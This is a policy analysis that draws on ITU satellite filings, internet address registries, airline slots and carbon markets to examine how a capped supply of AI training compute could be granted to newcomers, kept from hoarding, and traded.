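Engineers at the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau check that a satellite filing is complete, that the frequency table allows the service, and that the signal stays within the power limits. They also work out which other countries the satellite might affect. They do not assess whether the operator has customers or money, or whether anyone else would make better use of the orbital position.

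Governments would be unlikely to accept an official in Geneva deciding what their country needs. The Bureau's checks are also quick to explain and hard to bias, but they do not discourage exaggerated claims, so the ITU relies on deadlines for that.

Governments compare applicants when they license spectrum at home, and some have found that winners don't keep their promises. In December 2000 the Swedish regulator awarded four licences for third-generation mobile networks to the companies that promised the widest coverage soonest. Telia, the largest Swedish operator, lost. The winners promised to reach nearly the whole population by the end of 2003, but Orange gave up in 2002 without building its network, and the others missed the deadline.

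### What a compute applicant could show

Need is a poor test for allocating compute. A bank with 486 devices needs about 486 addresses, but a developer can nearly always get a better model from more chips, so even an honest forecast has no natural limit. The 80% rule would not work well either, because anyone can keep a chip busy with worthless calculations, whereas an address in use generally serves a customer or a machine.

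An authority could judge the project itself, including the team, the data, the planned FLOP and the model's purpose. This would require reviewers who understand training plans. Scientists already do something similar when they rank proposals for time on the US government's largest supercomputers. But most specialists in frontier training work for a few companies that would be either applicants or their competitors, so applicants would be reluctant to show them their plans.

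Safety evidence would be the most relevant thing to request. An applicant could submit test results from its earlier models, show how it protects model weights from theft, and say what findings would make it stop a training run. But a newcomer has no earlier models to test, so incumbents would look safer in their applications. Applicants would also choose which results to submit unless outside evaluators ran the tests.

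Applicants can easily promise public benefits that are hard to check afterwards, as the Swedish licences showed. Even if an application for a model to help African farmers is sincere, the same chips could train a general model instead. Inspectors would have to check what the recipient did with its grant.

Proof of financing is easy to check, but requiring it excludes the people a reserve is supposed to help. At the Horinger campus's cost of about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, an applicant granted 10,000 would need about $790 million for equipment and buildings. Renting that many for 90 days, at an assumed $2 an hour per chip, would cost about $43 million, which is still a lot for a university.

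The registries' practice of making small first grants and further grants for proven use would also need rethinking. An internet provider proves use by connecting more customers. If an AI developer proved it by building more capable models, the authority would be speeding up the work that the cap was meant to slow. The authority could instead base the next grant on the developer's safety record.

The simplest rule would probably be to set a pass mark on safety and security and give equal grants to applicants who pass, with a lottery or a queue if too many do. Flat grants gave applicants for internet addresses no reason to inflate their forecasts. With compute, they would also spare judges from deciding whether a medical model deserved more than a translation model, but they would give applicants a reason to set up extra entities to collect more grants.

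AI developers would have a stronger reason to apply through other companies than address collectors had. At today's prices a /22 is worth about $30,000, while permission to run another 10,000 chips could be worth millions to a developer that had reached its quota. It could fund 20 start-ups, have each apply separately, and control 200,000 chips. A limit per ultimate owner would catch the simplest cases, but it would miss a start-up that is independent on paper and has agreed to hand over its model.

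### Two hundred grants of 10,000 chips

Suppose governments reserve 2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the example cap, for newcomers and hand them out in grants of 10,000. That would be enough for 200 applicants. At 40% utilisation, each could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows what other grant sizes would allow.

| Grant (H100-equivalents) | Applicants served at once | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
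|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3 × 10^25 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 20 | 3 × 10^26 | 29 days | 290 days |

A newcomer granted 10,000 chips would need most of a year for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the frontier in early 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the scale the largest runs have been approaching, would take eight years. The newcomer would also have to use the same chips for its experiments and failed runs.

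Better algorithms would help the newcomer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, 3 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve about as much as 2 × 10^26 FLOP did in early 2025. The newcomer could then train a model close to the best of early 2025, provided it knew the methods that leading companies keep secret.

A small share of addresses is much more useful than a small share of compute. If 60 households share each address, a provider with a /24 (256 addresses) can serve about 15,000 households, and they can all reach the same internet as a large provider's customers. Someone who uses a small share of compute to train a weaker model has to compete with stronger models that customers can already rent from abroad.

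The small grants could still be useful. With 10,000 chips, a laboratory could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in 12 days. Barnett's figures suggest that researchers could have found many important algorithms with far fewer chips. The grants would suit universities, safety researchers, and companies making models for one language or one branch of medicine. They would not create new rivals to the leading developers, which some supporters of a cap would consider an advantage.

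Governments that did want new frontier developers would have to help fewer of them. The same reserve could support 20 developers with 100,000 chips each. Developers could also take turns using the chips, which would be harder with addresses. If each had its 100,000 chips for 90 days, about 80 developers a year could each do a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Few newcomers would spend $8 billion on a cluster they could use for only three months, so the authority or a cloud company would have to own the machines.

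Ten holders of small grants might pool them for a single training run. The authority would then have to tell a real consortium from ten companies set up by one large developer. The internet address registry RIPE NCC faced a similar problem, and in 2016 its members decided it was better to allow extra accounts than to keep looking for disguised ones.

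## Preventing holders from hoarding unused shares

An applicant can pass every test and then leave its share unused, and nobody else can use the share while the applicant holds it. Satellite operators ran into this problem decades ago, because reserving a place in orbit cost almost nothing and filling it could cost more than $100 million.

### Tonga's orbital positions

In March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people with no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions, almost 9% of the world's total. The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American and former chief strategic planner at Intelsat. Nilson's earlier company had obtained an American licence for two positions, but the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), withdrew it in 1985 because the company lacked the money to use them, according to van Fossen's *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the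 International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (1999). The ITU let any member government file for an empty position free of charge and without proof of funds, and Nilson persuaded the king of Tonga to do so. The government approved a company called Tongasat to pursue the plan in 1988, according to a Tongan presentation to the ITU. Tongasat hoped to lease each position for about $2 million a year.

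Intelsat asked the ITU to change its rules, and five of its member countries complained that Tonga was warehousing orbital positions for profit. In June 1991 Tonga gave up ten of its claims and kept six. It soon added three more, which made it the sixth-largest holder of ITU-approved positions, after the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

Some of these positions did get satellites. Tongasat leased them to Rimsat, an American company that filled them with cheap Russian satellites from 1993. Customers could rent a relay channel for as little as $700,000 a year, less than half the usual price. Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995 and the Russians took the satellites back. Tonga's speculation therefore lowered prices for broadcasters in Asia for a while, and a rule that prevented the speculation would also have prevented the lower prices.

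In 1992 an Indonesian operator moved an old satellite into one of Tonga's empty orbital positions, on the grounds that nobody was using it. Tonga threatened to move a satellite into an Indonesian position and jam the country's telecommunications. The two governments agreed to share the Tongan position in 1993, then quarrelled over it for several more years.

### The queue in Geneva

Other governments were filing for far more satellites than they could launch. *More On Paper Satellites* (Oberst, 2001) compared about 42 requests a month with about 75 satellites launched a year, or nearly seven requests for each satellite launched. That ratio exaggerates the number of satellites that existed only on paper, because many requests only modified earlier ones. At one point modifications made up 60% of a backlog of about 1,400 requests, according to the ITU's *SATBAG report to WRC-03* (2003), written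 by a group that members had set up to clear the queue. Operators who did intend to launch were also delayed. In January 2002 the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau was taking 154 weeks, almost three years, to process a request.

The ITU attributed over-filing to incentives. Coordination was free, there was no penalty for failing to build, and a government could hope to resell a position later. A 2002 ITU article called over-filing "completely economically rational".

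The members' first remedy, in 1997, was to require proof of a real project. Under Resolution 49, a government had to name the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company and give the delivery and launch dates. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2004) judged that this had little impact on the backlog. Unlike the FCC's rule, the resolution did not test whether the operator could pay. A government could also send the details near the end of its time limit, so a paper satellite could keep its place until then. The rule is still in force, and in a recent letter the ITU warned a government that the Bureau would start cancelling a filing if the details did not arrive.

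The ITU then began charging governments for processing any filing it received after 7 November 1998. Henri (2014), who ran the ITU's space department, notes in *Orbit/Spectrum International Regulatory Framework* that these fees may not exceed the actual cost. Via Satellite reported that the ITU wanted to use the fees to deter paper satellites, but that its members refused because they regarded filing as a sovereign right.

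The fees seem to have deterred them anyway. Requests fell from more than 40 a month to an average of 17.5 in 2002, when the ITU applied the charges. The backlog group attributed part of the fall to the weak economy, and the two effects are hard to separate because telecoms companies were cutting their plans everywhere. Withdrawals of existing filings are better evidence, because a slump gives governments no reason to abandon a filing that is free to keep. By March 2003 they had withdrawn 98 requests, more than three times as many as in the whole of 2002, according to Via Satellite (2003). Another 28 bills were overdue, averaging only about $7,000, and a government that would not pay that much to keep a filing was unlikely to pay for a satellite. Via Satellite's *ITU Wrestles With Filing Fees* (2005) reported that 139 bills to 17 governments were overdue by the end of 2004, and that the ITU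 had cancelled most of the filings they covered.

The 1997 conference also cut the time for getting a satellite into service from nine years to seven. A deadline eventually removes unused filings, but it does little to discourage new ones, since an operator can still hold a place for seven years by filing some paperwork. In Via Satellite's *Paper Satellites* (2010), Henri described over-filing as a problem of the late 1990s, and by 2010 the Bureau had cleared its backlog. Extra staff and better software helped, so it is unclear how much the deadline contributed. The ITU's twelve-member board does enforce the deadline, and Advanced Television's *ITU toughens up on late satellites* reports that it has refused to give some operators more time.

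Operators found that they could meet the deadline with an old satellite. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) describes how Tongasat bought an ageing satellite, renamed it ESIAFI-1 and moved it to one of Tonga's positions. Sceptics called it a placeholder. The rules also set no minimum stay, so an operator could park a satellite briefly, declare the position in use, and move the satellite to the next one.

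The 2012 conference therefore required a geostationary satellite to stay in position for 90 days in a row before the filing counted as in use. Operators could still meet this rule by renting an old satellite for three months. In 2015 the members made governments disclose whether the same satellite had recently been used to claim other positions, but did not forbid this. They had gone further in one band reserved for television, where the ITU gives each satellite a permanent identity number and governments must report when it moves. A compute authority could likewise give each chip a permanent number and require holders to report when the chips move, so that two holders could not count the same machines as proof of use.

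### Filing for a hundred thousand satellites

Zhang (2022) notes in the ITU slides *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that, under the old rules, one satellite in one orbital plane was enough to bring a whole low-orbit constellation into use. An operator could have launched a single satellite and kept its priority for thousands of satellites.

In 2019 the members adopted milestones for the main commercial bands. An operator must launch 10% of its satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, 50% within five years and all of them within seven. SpaceNews reports that an operator that falls short keeps rights in proportion to what it has launched. An operator that misses the first milestone may keep rights to ten times as many satellites as it has in orbit, and one that misses the second may keep rights to twice as many. After 14 years, the entry shrinks to the satellites that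 exist. In 2023 the members limited how far satellites may stray from their filed orbits and required operators to report if a finished constellation later shrinks.

Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021, two years after the milestones were introduced. The filing is linked to E-Space, a satellite company founded by Greg Wyler. In the last week of December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites, including two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 each, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The institute named as the operator of both constellations was registered only on 30 December and had no website (Hill, *No more room in space?*). By June 2026, China's reported total was 244,000 (Forrester, 2026, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*). The table shows what the milestones require.

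| Filing | Satellites | Needed after 7 years | After 9 years | After 12 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2021 | about 327,000 | one per constellation, by 2028 | 32,700, by 2030 | 163,500, by 2033 | all, by 2035 |
| CTC-1 and CTC-2, 2025 | 193,428 | two, by 2032 | about 19,300, by 2034 | 96,714, by 2037 | all, by 2039 |

China could therefore keep its place for 193,428 satellites until the end of 2034 by launching two satellites. Forrester points out that the filing binds later applicants even if China has launched nothing. He thinks the filing looks real, and it may be, since China has a strong reason to want a rival to Starlink, but the rules would treat a bluff the same. Full deployment is also doubtful because the first milestone requires about 19,300 satellites, more than the total number in orbit in mid-2026.

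American companies have asked for even more, though mostly from their own regulator. SpaceX applied to the FCC in July 2026 for 100,000 satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*), on top of a January application for up to a million satellites that would serve as orbiting data centres. *1.7 Million Satellites* (Canales, 2026) puts the total of all companies' plans at roughly 1.7 million, against about 14,500 satellites now in orbit. SpaceX also filed through Tonga in October 2023 for 29,988 satellites under the name ESIAFI II (de Selding, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*).

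The milestones have not discouraged very large filings, although it is too early to know how many places they will free. Fees could discourage such filings, but only if they rose with the number of satellites. A group that reported to the ITU's governing council in 2025 wanted large constellations to pay more, but a US proposal to the ITU that year included a ceiling to keep the bill below several hundred thousand Swiss francs. Even half a million francs would be only about five francs per satellite in CTC-1.

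### Unused internet addresses

Address registries have a similar problem with holders who received far more than they needed. Estimates of how much address space is idle depend heavily on how it is measured. Researchers who pinged every announced address between 2005 and 2007 got replies from only 3.6% of allocated addresses, but firewalls and home routers often ignore pings. *Lost in Space* (Dainotti, Benson and colleagues, 2014) combined pings with traffic records from a Swiss academic network, a European internet provider, a large exchange point and a block of addresses that receives only stray traffic. It filtered out packets with forged addresses, then looked for evidence that each block of 256 addresses was in use.

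They found activity in 5.3 million blocks, or 37% of the usable space. Another 3.4 million blocks belonged to organisations that did not announce them to the rest of the internet. Only 9.5% of the legacy blocks were active, and most of the unused space was in the United States. A block with a single busy address counted as used, so the share of idle addresses was higher than the share of idle blocks. Richter, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Counting*, used the logs of a company that delivers web content to count individual addresses. They saw 1.2 billion active in 2015, about a third of the addresses the registries had given out. Their count missed many servers and routers, which rarely fetch web pages.

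The most recent figure looks much better, but it measures whether holders announce their addresses to the internet's routing system, not whether they use them. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) finds that holders do not announce about 16% of allocated addresses, or roughly 590 million, down from 38% in 2003. Much of the fall came from two holders. In early 2021 the US Department of Defense began announcing seven of its /8 blocks, and in December 2024 Amazon announced another 81 million addresses. The Pentagon described its announcement as a test to find and prevent unauthorised use of its space, so the sharp fall in unannounced addresses did not reflect a matching rise in connected machines. Any authority that measures use by a simple signal should expect large holders to produce that signal even when they leave their shares unused.

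Registries have hardly ever taken back idle addresses. As of 2015, Richter and colleagues knew of no case in which a registry had reclaimed allocated space against the holder's will, unless the holder had ceased to exist. ARIN later recovered several hundred thousand addresses from a company that had obtained them by fraud. Voluntary requests also had little effect. RIPE NCC contacted 400 holders of legacy addresses, and 16 returned some. In 2007, ARIN sent more than 18,000 letters inviting legacy holders to sign a contract, and three years later fewer than 1,000 had asked for one. Stanford University returned its /8 in 2000, when addresses had little market value.

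The registries had good reasons not to reclaim unused addresses. Legacy holders had never signed anything that allowed it. An address that nobody announces on the public internet may still serve a private network, so proving that it was idle would mean inspecting the holder's equipment. A large holder could also afford a long lawsuit. Governments could avoid the first problem by writing the conditions for losing a compute quota into the original grant. It would be much harder to add them after companies had spent billions of dollars assuming the quota was theirs.

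### What would count as hoarding compute

A compute holder hoards when it keeps a share it does not plan to use, to deny it to a rival or to profit from it later. Inspectors cannot see a holder's plans, and idle capacity is often innocent. A developer may still be building the data centre its quota is for, or its engineers may leave chips free between runs while they study the results. A holder's plans may also change when someone offers to rent the share, as in Tonga's case.

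The most damaging form of hoarding would be holding idle quota that blocks a competitor. An internet provider that sits on spare addresses makes its rivals pay more for theirs, but those rivals can still share addresses among customers. Under an aggregate cap, a company that holds a tenth of the total and uses only half its share removes a twentieth of the total from the market, and competitors may have no substitute. The leading developers would have the most to gain from this, because they would lose more from competing with a newcomer that has 100,000 chips than from leaving a permission unused.

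Hoarding could also begin before the cap takes effect, because companies would buy chips ahead of any count used to set their quotas. If they all doubled their holdings, none would gain a larger share, but the world would have twice as many chips, making the cap harder to enforce.

Baseline years also invite false claims. A company could enlarge its record by reporting chips it was only renting, counting the same chips under two subsidiaries, or labeling ordinary customer service "frontier training" for a year. The European Union's carbon market had a similar problem when it began in 2005. Governments gave out permits based largely on projections and companies' own data, and the first verified emissions, published in 2006, were well below the number of permits. The permit price roughly halved within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007. For compute, the authority could use chip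 makers' past shipping records instead of companies' declarations, although those records would miss smuggled chips and would not show how the chips were used.

### Use-or-lose on a quota of one million

The usual remedy for hoarding is to take back unused shares. Suppose a developer has a quota of 1 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the example cap, and owns that many chips. It must use at least 80% of the quota for frontier training over the year or lose the unused part. This year it has worthwhile work for only 600,000 chips.

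If the company does nothing, it loses quota for 400,000 chips, which would cost about $32 billion to equip at the price of the Horinger campus. To keep that quota, it only has to find work for another 200,000 chips. Nearly any company would pay for the electricity, which would cost about $100 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, before cooling.

A developer could meet a minimum-use rule by running meaningless calculations, as cheaply as an internet provider could invent customers to justify its addresses. But real work would cost the same, so the developer would more likely start the training runs it had decided to skip. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 chips deliver about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for eight runs of 3 × 10^26. If every holder responded this way, the rule would raise the compute in frontier training by a third, from 6 million H100-equivalents to 8 million, with no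 change in the cap.

Reassigning unused shares would work well for addresses and orbits, since nobody is worse off when an idle address comes into use. But a government that caps compute for safety wants less training, so an unused quota does some good. Reassigning it to whoever is most eager to train would remove that benefit.

It would also punish caution. Suppose another developer with the same quota plans to keep 900,000 chips busy, but stops a run on 300,000 of them for six months because tests on the partly trained model alarmed its engineers. Its average use for the year falls to 750,000 chips, or 75% of its quota, and it loses a quarter of the quota, probably to a competitor that did not stop. An exemption for safety pauses would help only if somebody could check the reasons, because otherwise any holder with idle chips could claim to be pausing for safety.

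Rules that take back unused shares can give holders a strong incentive to use shares they don't need, as airlines have shown. European airlines normally have to use 80% of their take-off and landing slots at busy airports to keep them for the next season. The EU lowered the threshold to 50% for the winter of 2021–22 because of the pandemic, but Lufthansa still expected to fly about 18,000 flights it did not need to keep its slots.

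Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, argue that nobody knows what level of compute is safe, and in practice the cap would be a compromise between governments that wanted very different figures. Unused quota would therefore be a margin of safety, and it would be unwise to encourage holders to use it up. Supporters of use-or-lose could reply that if governments have set the cap at a level they consider safe, full use is safe too, and they should care only about who gets the chips. But this assumes that governments know the safe level.

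The ITU's milestones test whether satellites are in orbit, regardless of the traffic they carry. A compute authority could likewise require holders to install chips but not require their use. Holders could then keep their quotas without training anything, but they would buy hardware they did not need, and that hardware would be ready to use if the agreement collapsed.

### Other ways to deal with idle quota

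Other rules would put less pressure on holders to train. The table shows how they would apply to the developer that has work for 600,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents.

| Rule | Likely response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quota expires each year, no penalty | Lets 400,000 lapse and gets them again next year | Rivals stay shut out |
| Fee of $1,000 a year per H100-equivalent of quota | Returns 400,000 and saves $400 million | A rich holder may pay to block a rival |
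| Return with credit | Returns 400,000 now and claims them later | Many holders may claim at once |
| No owner may hold more than 5% of the cap | Never receives more than 500,000 | Owners hide behind separate companies |

Yearly expiry stops a developer from leaving its quota unused for three years and then running three years' worth of training at once. But it gives the developer no reason to let a newcomer use the idle part.

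A fee would discourage hoarding, and it has the best record of the ITU's remedies. Holders would pay for their quota whether they used it or not, so they could save money by giving up idle quota but not by running pointless jobs. A chip that rents for $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year, so an annual fee of $1,000 per chip would be a small burden on quota in use. Whether it would free idle quota depends on what blocking a rival is worth to the holder, and for the largest developers that could be well over $400 million. The fee could rise with the size of the holding, and it would have to spare the smallest holders. Otherwise, an African country with an equal part of the continent's reserve would owe about $7.4 million a year, and many governments would have to surrender the share that the reserve was meant to protect.

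The ITU lets an operator whose satellite has failed suspend its entry for up to three years and then resume. A developer could similarly return part of its quota for a year or two and keep the right to reclaim it. That would suit a developer that paused for safety, provided the authority kept the returned quota out of use. If the authority lent the quota to competitors, a careful developer would know that its pause helped a less careful one.

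Crediting a developer with more than its original quota would be a mistake, though. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, 400,000 chips used next year will do the work of 1.2 million this year, so a developer that got back every chip-year it saved would gain by waiting. The authority would have to cut each credit by two thirds a year just to keep the cap's effect the same.

Limiting how much each owner can hold removes the need to check whether shares are being used, as the one-block rule did for the last internet addresses. The FCC also limited how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in the same area from 1994 to 2003. Under a 5% limit on the example cap, at least 20 owners would have to share the total, and no single owner could shut out a newcomer by leaving its quota unused. Several companies probably hold more than 5% already, so the limit would force them to stop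 using some of their chips, and the cap needs their consent. It might be possible to introduce the limit gradually by letting current holders keep what they have but giving them no share of any later increase in the cap.

A modest fee that rises with the size of the holding, combined with yearly expiry and a protected right to pause use, would probably free more idle quota than it led holders to use up needlessly. Some quota would still sit idle. The remaining remedy is to let holders sell what they don't need, so that even hoarders can make money by giving it up.

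## Allowing shares to be sold and transferred

For most of their history the internet registries did not let anyone sell addresses. Holders were supposed to return blocks they no longer needed, but few did, because they earned nothing by it. As the free pools shrank, engineers in each region argued over whether to allow sales. Opponents disliked people profiting from numbers they had received free. Supporters replied that sales would happen anyway, because a buyer can use addresses whether or not a registry records the sale, and that unrecorded sales would make the public database list the wrong holders. RIPE NCC allowed transfers in December 2008, ARIN in 2009 and APNIC in 2010.

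The first famous sale came soon afterwards, in March 2011, when Microsoft agreed to buy 666,624 legacy addresses from Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms company, for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. ARIN was still giving addresses away for little more than an annual fee, but it had just limited each grant to three months' supply, which may be why Microsoft was willing to pay. ARIN took part in the transfer and presented it as compliant with its rules. Richter and colleagues report that Milton Mueller and his colleagues doubted this, believing that ARIN probably never tested Microsoft's need for the addresses and that its role was a "face-saving exercise".

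It is still unclear what legal rights a buyer of internet addresses gets. The contracts of ARIN, RIPE NCC and AFRINIC state that addresses are not the holder's property, and Vincentas Grinius writes on CircleID that courts have hardly tested the question. In practice, a buyer pays the seller to cooperate in changing the register.

### A sale from Ohio to Singapore

Suppose a university in Ohio has a spare block of 65,536 addresses and a hosting company in Singapore wants it. A broker introduces them and checks the block's history, since mail systems may still reject messages from addresses that spammers once used. The two sides agree on $20 an address, about $1.3 million in total, with no involvement from the registries in setting the price. The buyer then pays an escrow agent. ARIN confirms that the university is the rightful holder, and APNIC asks the hosting company to justify its need.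 Once both registries approve, they update their records, the agent releases the money, and the company announces the block from its own routers.

Each registry has its own conditions. The table combines the NRO's comparison with ARIN's policy manual.

| Registry | What a buyer must show | Wait before reselling |
|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | Need, as for a new grant | 12 months after receiving any addresses |
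| APNIC | Need, except for legacy blocks | 5 years for blocks from its last /8 |
| ARIN | Need for up to 24 months' supply | 12 months, or 5 years for blocks from the waiting list |
| LACNIC | Need, as for a new grant | 3 years after a grant, 1 year after a purchase |
| RIPE NCC | An intention to assign the addresses to users | 24 months |

The needs test for buyers is fairly mild. ARIN lets a newcomer buy 256 addresses without proving need, and a holder that uses 80% of its space can buy up to 65,536 more every six months. A company that takes over another gets the acquired company's addresses without a needs test. The waiting periods do more to discourage speculation, because a trader has to bear the risk of a falling price for a year or more. LACNIC and AFRINIC also refuse new grants for a year to anyone who has just sold addresses.

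Addresses can be traded between regions only if each region's registry accepts the other's rules. When RIPE NCC dropped its needs test in 2014, its members could not buy from North America, where most of the spare addresses were, because ARIN allowed transfers only to registries that tested need. RIPE NCC now asks these buyers for a five-year plan, and ARIN accepted this small concession despite the large difference between their policies.

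### Prices and windfalls

| Date | Sale or quotation | Price per address |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Nortel to Microsoft, 666,624 addresses | $11.25 |
| December 2011 | Borders, a bankrupt bookseller, to Cerner, 65,536 addresses | $12 |
| 2019 | A radio amateurs' non-profit to Amazon, 4.2 million addresses | about $26 |
| Early 2022 | Typical brokers' prices at the peak | $50 to $60 |
| October 2025 | IPv4.Global's price for a block of 256 | about $29 |

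The price of an address stayed near $10 until about 2016, then rose for six years as cloud companies built up their stocks. It has since fallen by about half, probably because those companies slowed their buying. A seller at the start of 2026 could expect about two and a half times what Nortel got per address, a gain of just under 7% a year.

Early holders had paid nothing for their addresses, so they made large gains when they sold them. In 2017 MIT announced that it would sell 8 million of its 16.8 million addresses, and Amazon bought them. The radio amateurs' organisation managed a /8 that Jon Postel's office had set aside for amateur radio in 1981. It sold a quarter of the block for about $108 million and used the money to start a grant programme. Whole /8 blocks from General Electric and other large American companies also went largely to cloud companies. At $20 an address, a /8 is worth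 about $336 million.

These sums came from buyers who needed addresses later, including providers in countries that had received few. Still, legal sales let a small provider in Europe buy a block now for about $7,500 instead of waiting more than a year for a free one.

### What trade did for idle addresses

Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis, who study internet governance, examined the early recorded sales with Hadi Asghari and found that most of the addresses came from legacy holders. Most of the idle space was in legacy blocks, which suggests that sales were moving idle addresses to new holders. Ioana Livadariu and colleagues compared published transfers with routing data in *A First Look at IPv4 Transfer Markets* (2013) and in a longer study in 2017. They concluded that the market broadly succeeded in moving addresses to networks that used them.

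But demand far exceeded supply. In February 2015, RIPE NCC's listing service had offers of fewer than a million addresses and requests for more than 17 million, according to Richter and colleagues. Buyers can also hoard, and trade moved many forgotten addresses to holders who were saving them for later. Amazon had probably bought most of the 81 million addresses that it left unannounced until late 2024, since it was founded too late to have received legacy blocks on that scale.

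Splitting address blocks for sale also burdens other networks, since every large router has to store a route for each separately announced block. In *Pricing and Efficiency in the Market for IP Addresses* (2015), Benjamin Edelman and Michael Schwarz found that free trade would move addresses to the networks that valued them most but would split blocks too much, because buyers and sellers ignore the burden on other networks. They proposed a rule to discourage excessive trading and argued that registries could apply it despite their limited powers.

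### Leases and unrecorded sales

Holders can also rent addresses out. In *When Wells Run Dry* (2020), Lars Prehn and colleagues found that purchase prices had roughly doubled since 2016, while rents differed widely between providers. Wholesale rents have recently been around 40 to 50 cents an address a month, or about $5 to $6 a year. Since February 2024, Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public address. That comes to about $44 a year, more than the address would cost to buy.

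A lease usually leaves the holder's name in the register, so the record may not show who is using the addresses. RIPE NCC offers formal temporary transfers, but holders can also lease without telling any registry. Unrecorded sales are even harder to detect. Livadariu and colleagues looked for them in routing data, where a sale may appear as a block moving from one network to another. Richter and colleagues point out that a company reorganising its own networks produces the same change, and that an idle block may not have appeared in the routing data before its sale. They conclude that nobody knows how many transfers take place outside the registries.

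A compute authority would have even more trouble with leases. The owner of a data centre, the company that holds the quota and the developer that trains the model could be three firms in three countries. If the authority recorded only the holder, inspectors would not know whose model the chips were training.

### Three proposals for trading compute

The idea of selling access to compute is already common. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) argues for a market in computing time, citing oil futures and the spectrum auctions that the economist Paul Milgrom helped design. Such a market would trade hours on chips, not permits to use the chips. A public price for chip time would still help an authority that issued permits, by showing roughly what a permit was worth and making suspiciously cheap sales between related companies easier to spot.

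In February 2026, Joel Christoph proposed tradable permits for high-stakes training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which runs were high-stakes, cap their total compute for a given period, and require developers to hold permits for them. Developers would need fewer permits per FLOP if independent evaluators judged their safeguards to be strong. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and revenue from auctioning permits would pay for auditing and safety evaluation in countries that lack them.

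Christoph takes the European carbon market as his model, which recovered from its early price crash after regulators tightened the cap. He credits the market with cutting the emissions it covers by about 47%, although subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed. He admits that compute is not itself harmful, and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold.

Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would use permits to slow automation across the economy. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would limit how fast companies may deploy new compute and robots, auction permits for that capacity, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. A comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that Americans would get a larger dividend than other people. The authors chose this because they thought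 it more plausible.

The plan could also use tradable permits for consumer hardware, such as gaming chips, which it otherwise leaves alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of these chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, someone might be able to collect enough for a secret AI project. Governments might then introduce cap-and-trade for consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI models, or cap only the chips without the redesign.

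Auctions avoid windfalls like those that early holders of addresses received. If governments gave out the example cap in proportion to existing holdings, and permits rented for $1,000 a year per H100-equivalent, American companies would receive permits worth $7.2 billion a year. Auctioning the whole cap would raise $10 billion a year, or little more than a dollar per person worldwide. Funding a dividend like Plan A's would require far more valuable permits, in an economy that AI had already transformed.

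Governments would negotiate how many permits to auction each year. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes over this number, apart from bargaining backed by the threat of destroying each other's data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that even loosely structured bargaining would improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. A permit market could not settle these disputes, because someone must set the total before trading can begin.

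### Allowances for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting the electricity that companies use to run models for customers. They leave out training because they think capping it would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They want to save energy and help small companies, which could earn money by selling spare allowances.

Each year, large companies would receive free allowances, measured in units of power such as a megawatt, which they could sell or save for later. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 70 one-megawatt allowances, not counting cooling. A company's allocation would be its recent FLOP multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per FLOP and by an adjustment factor, which the regulator could lower for companies that broke the rules. Companies that used less electricity per FLOP than the benchmark would have allowances to sell.

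Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to show that letting companies sell unused allowances would reduce computation. A company that performs x FLOP loses x^(−k) from its model's imperfections, where k measures how quickly more compute improves the results, and pays a running cost of a per FLOP. The sum of the two is lowest at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company can sell unused allowances for b per FLOP, each FLOP costs it a + b, because it gives up a sale, and the best amount falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and an allowance price equal to the running cost, the company performs 29% less computation. The number of free allowances affects whether the company buys or sells, but not how much computation it performs.

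The model's result assumes that allowances have a price. If regulators issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and nobody would compute less. This could easily happen, because each company's allocation grows with its own use, so the total is not fixed. A company that halved its electricity per FLOP could also perform twice as many FLOP with the same allowances, which would be a good outcome if the concern is electricity use but not if it is the number of FLOP.

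Leaving out training also makes the scheme poorly suited to capping frontier development. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts takes roughly 10^27 FLOP a year, about as much as the largest training runs. A company facing a limit on serving customers could move its chips to training, which the scheme would not limit.

### The price of a good safety record

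The effects of Christoph's risk multiplier depend heavily on the values chosen. Suppose one permit covers one FLOP, and the multiplier is 0.8 for a developer with excellent safeguards and 1.5 for one with poor safeguards. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the first developer would need 0.8 × 10^26 permits and the second would need 1.5 × 10^26.

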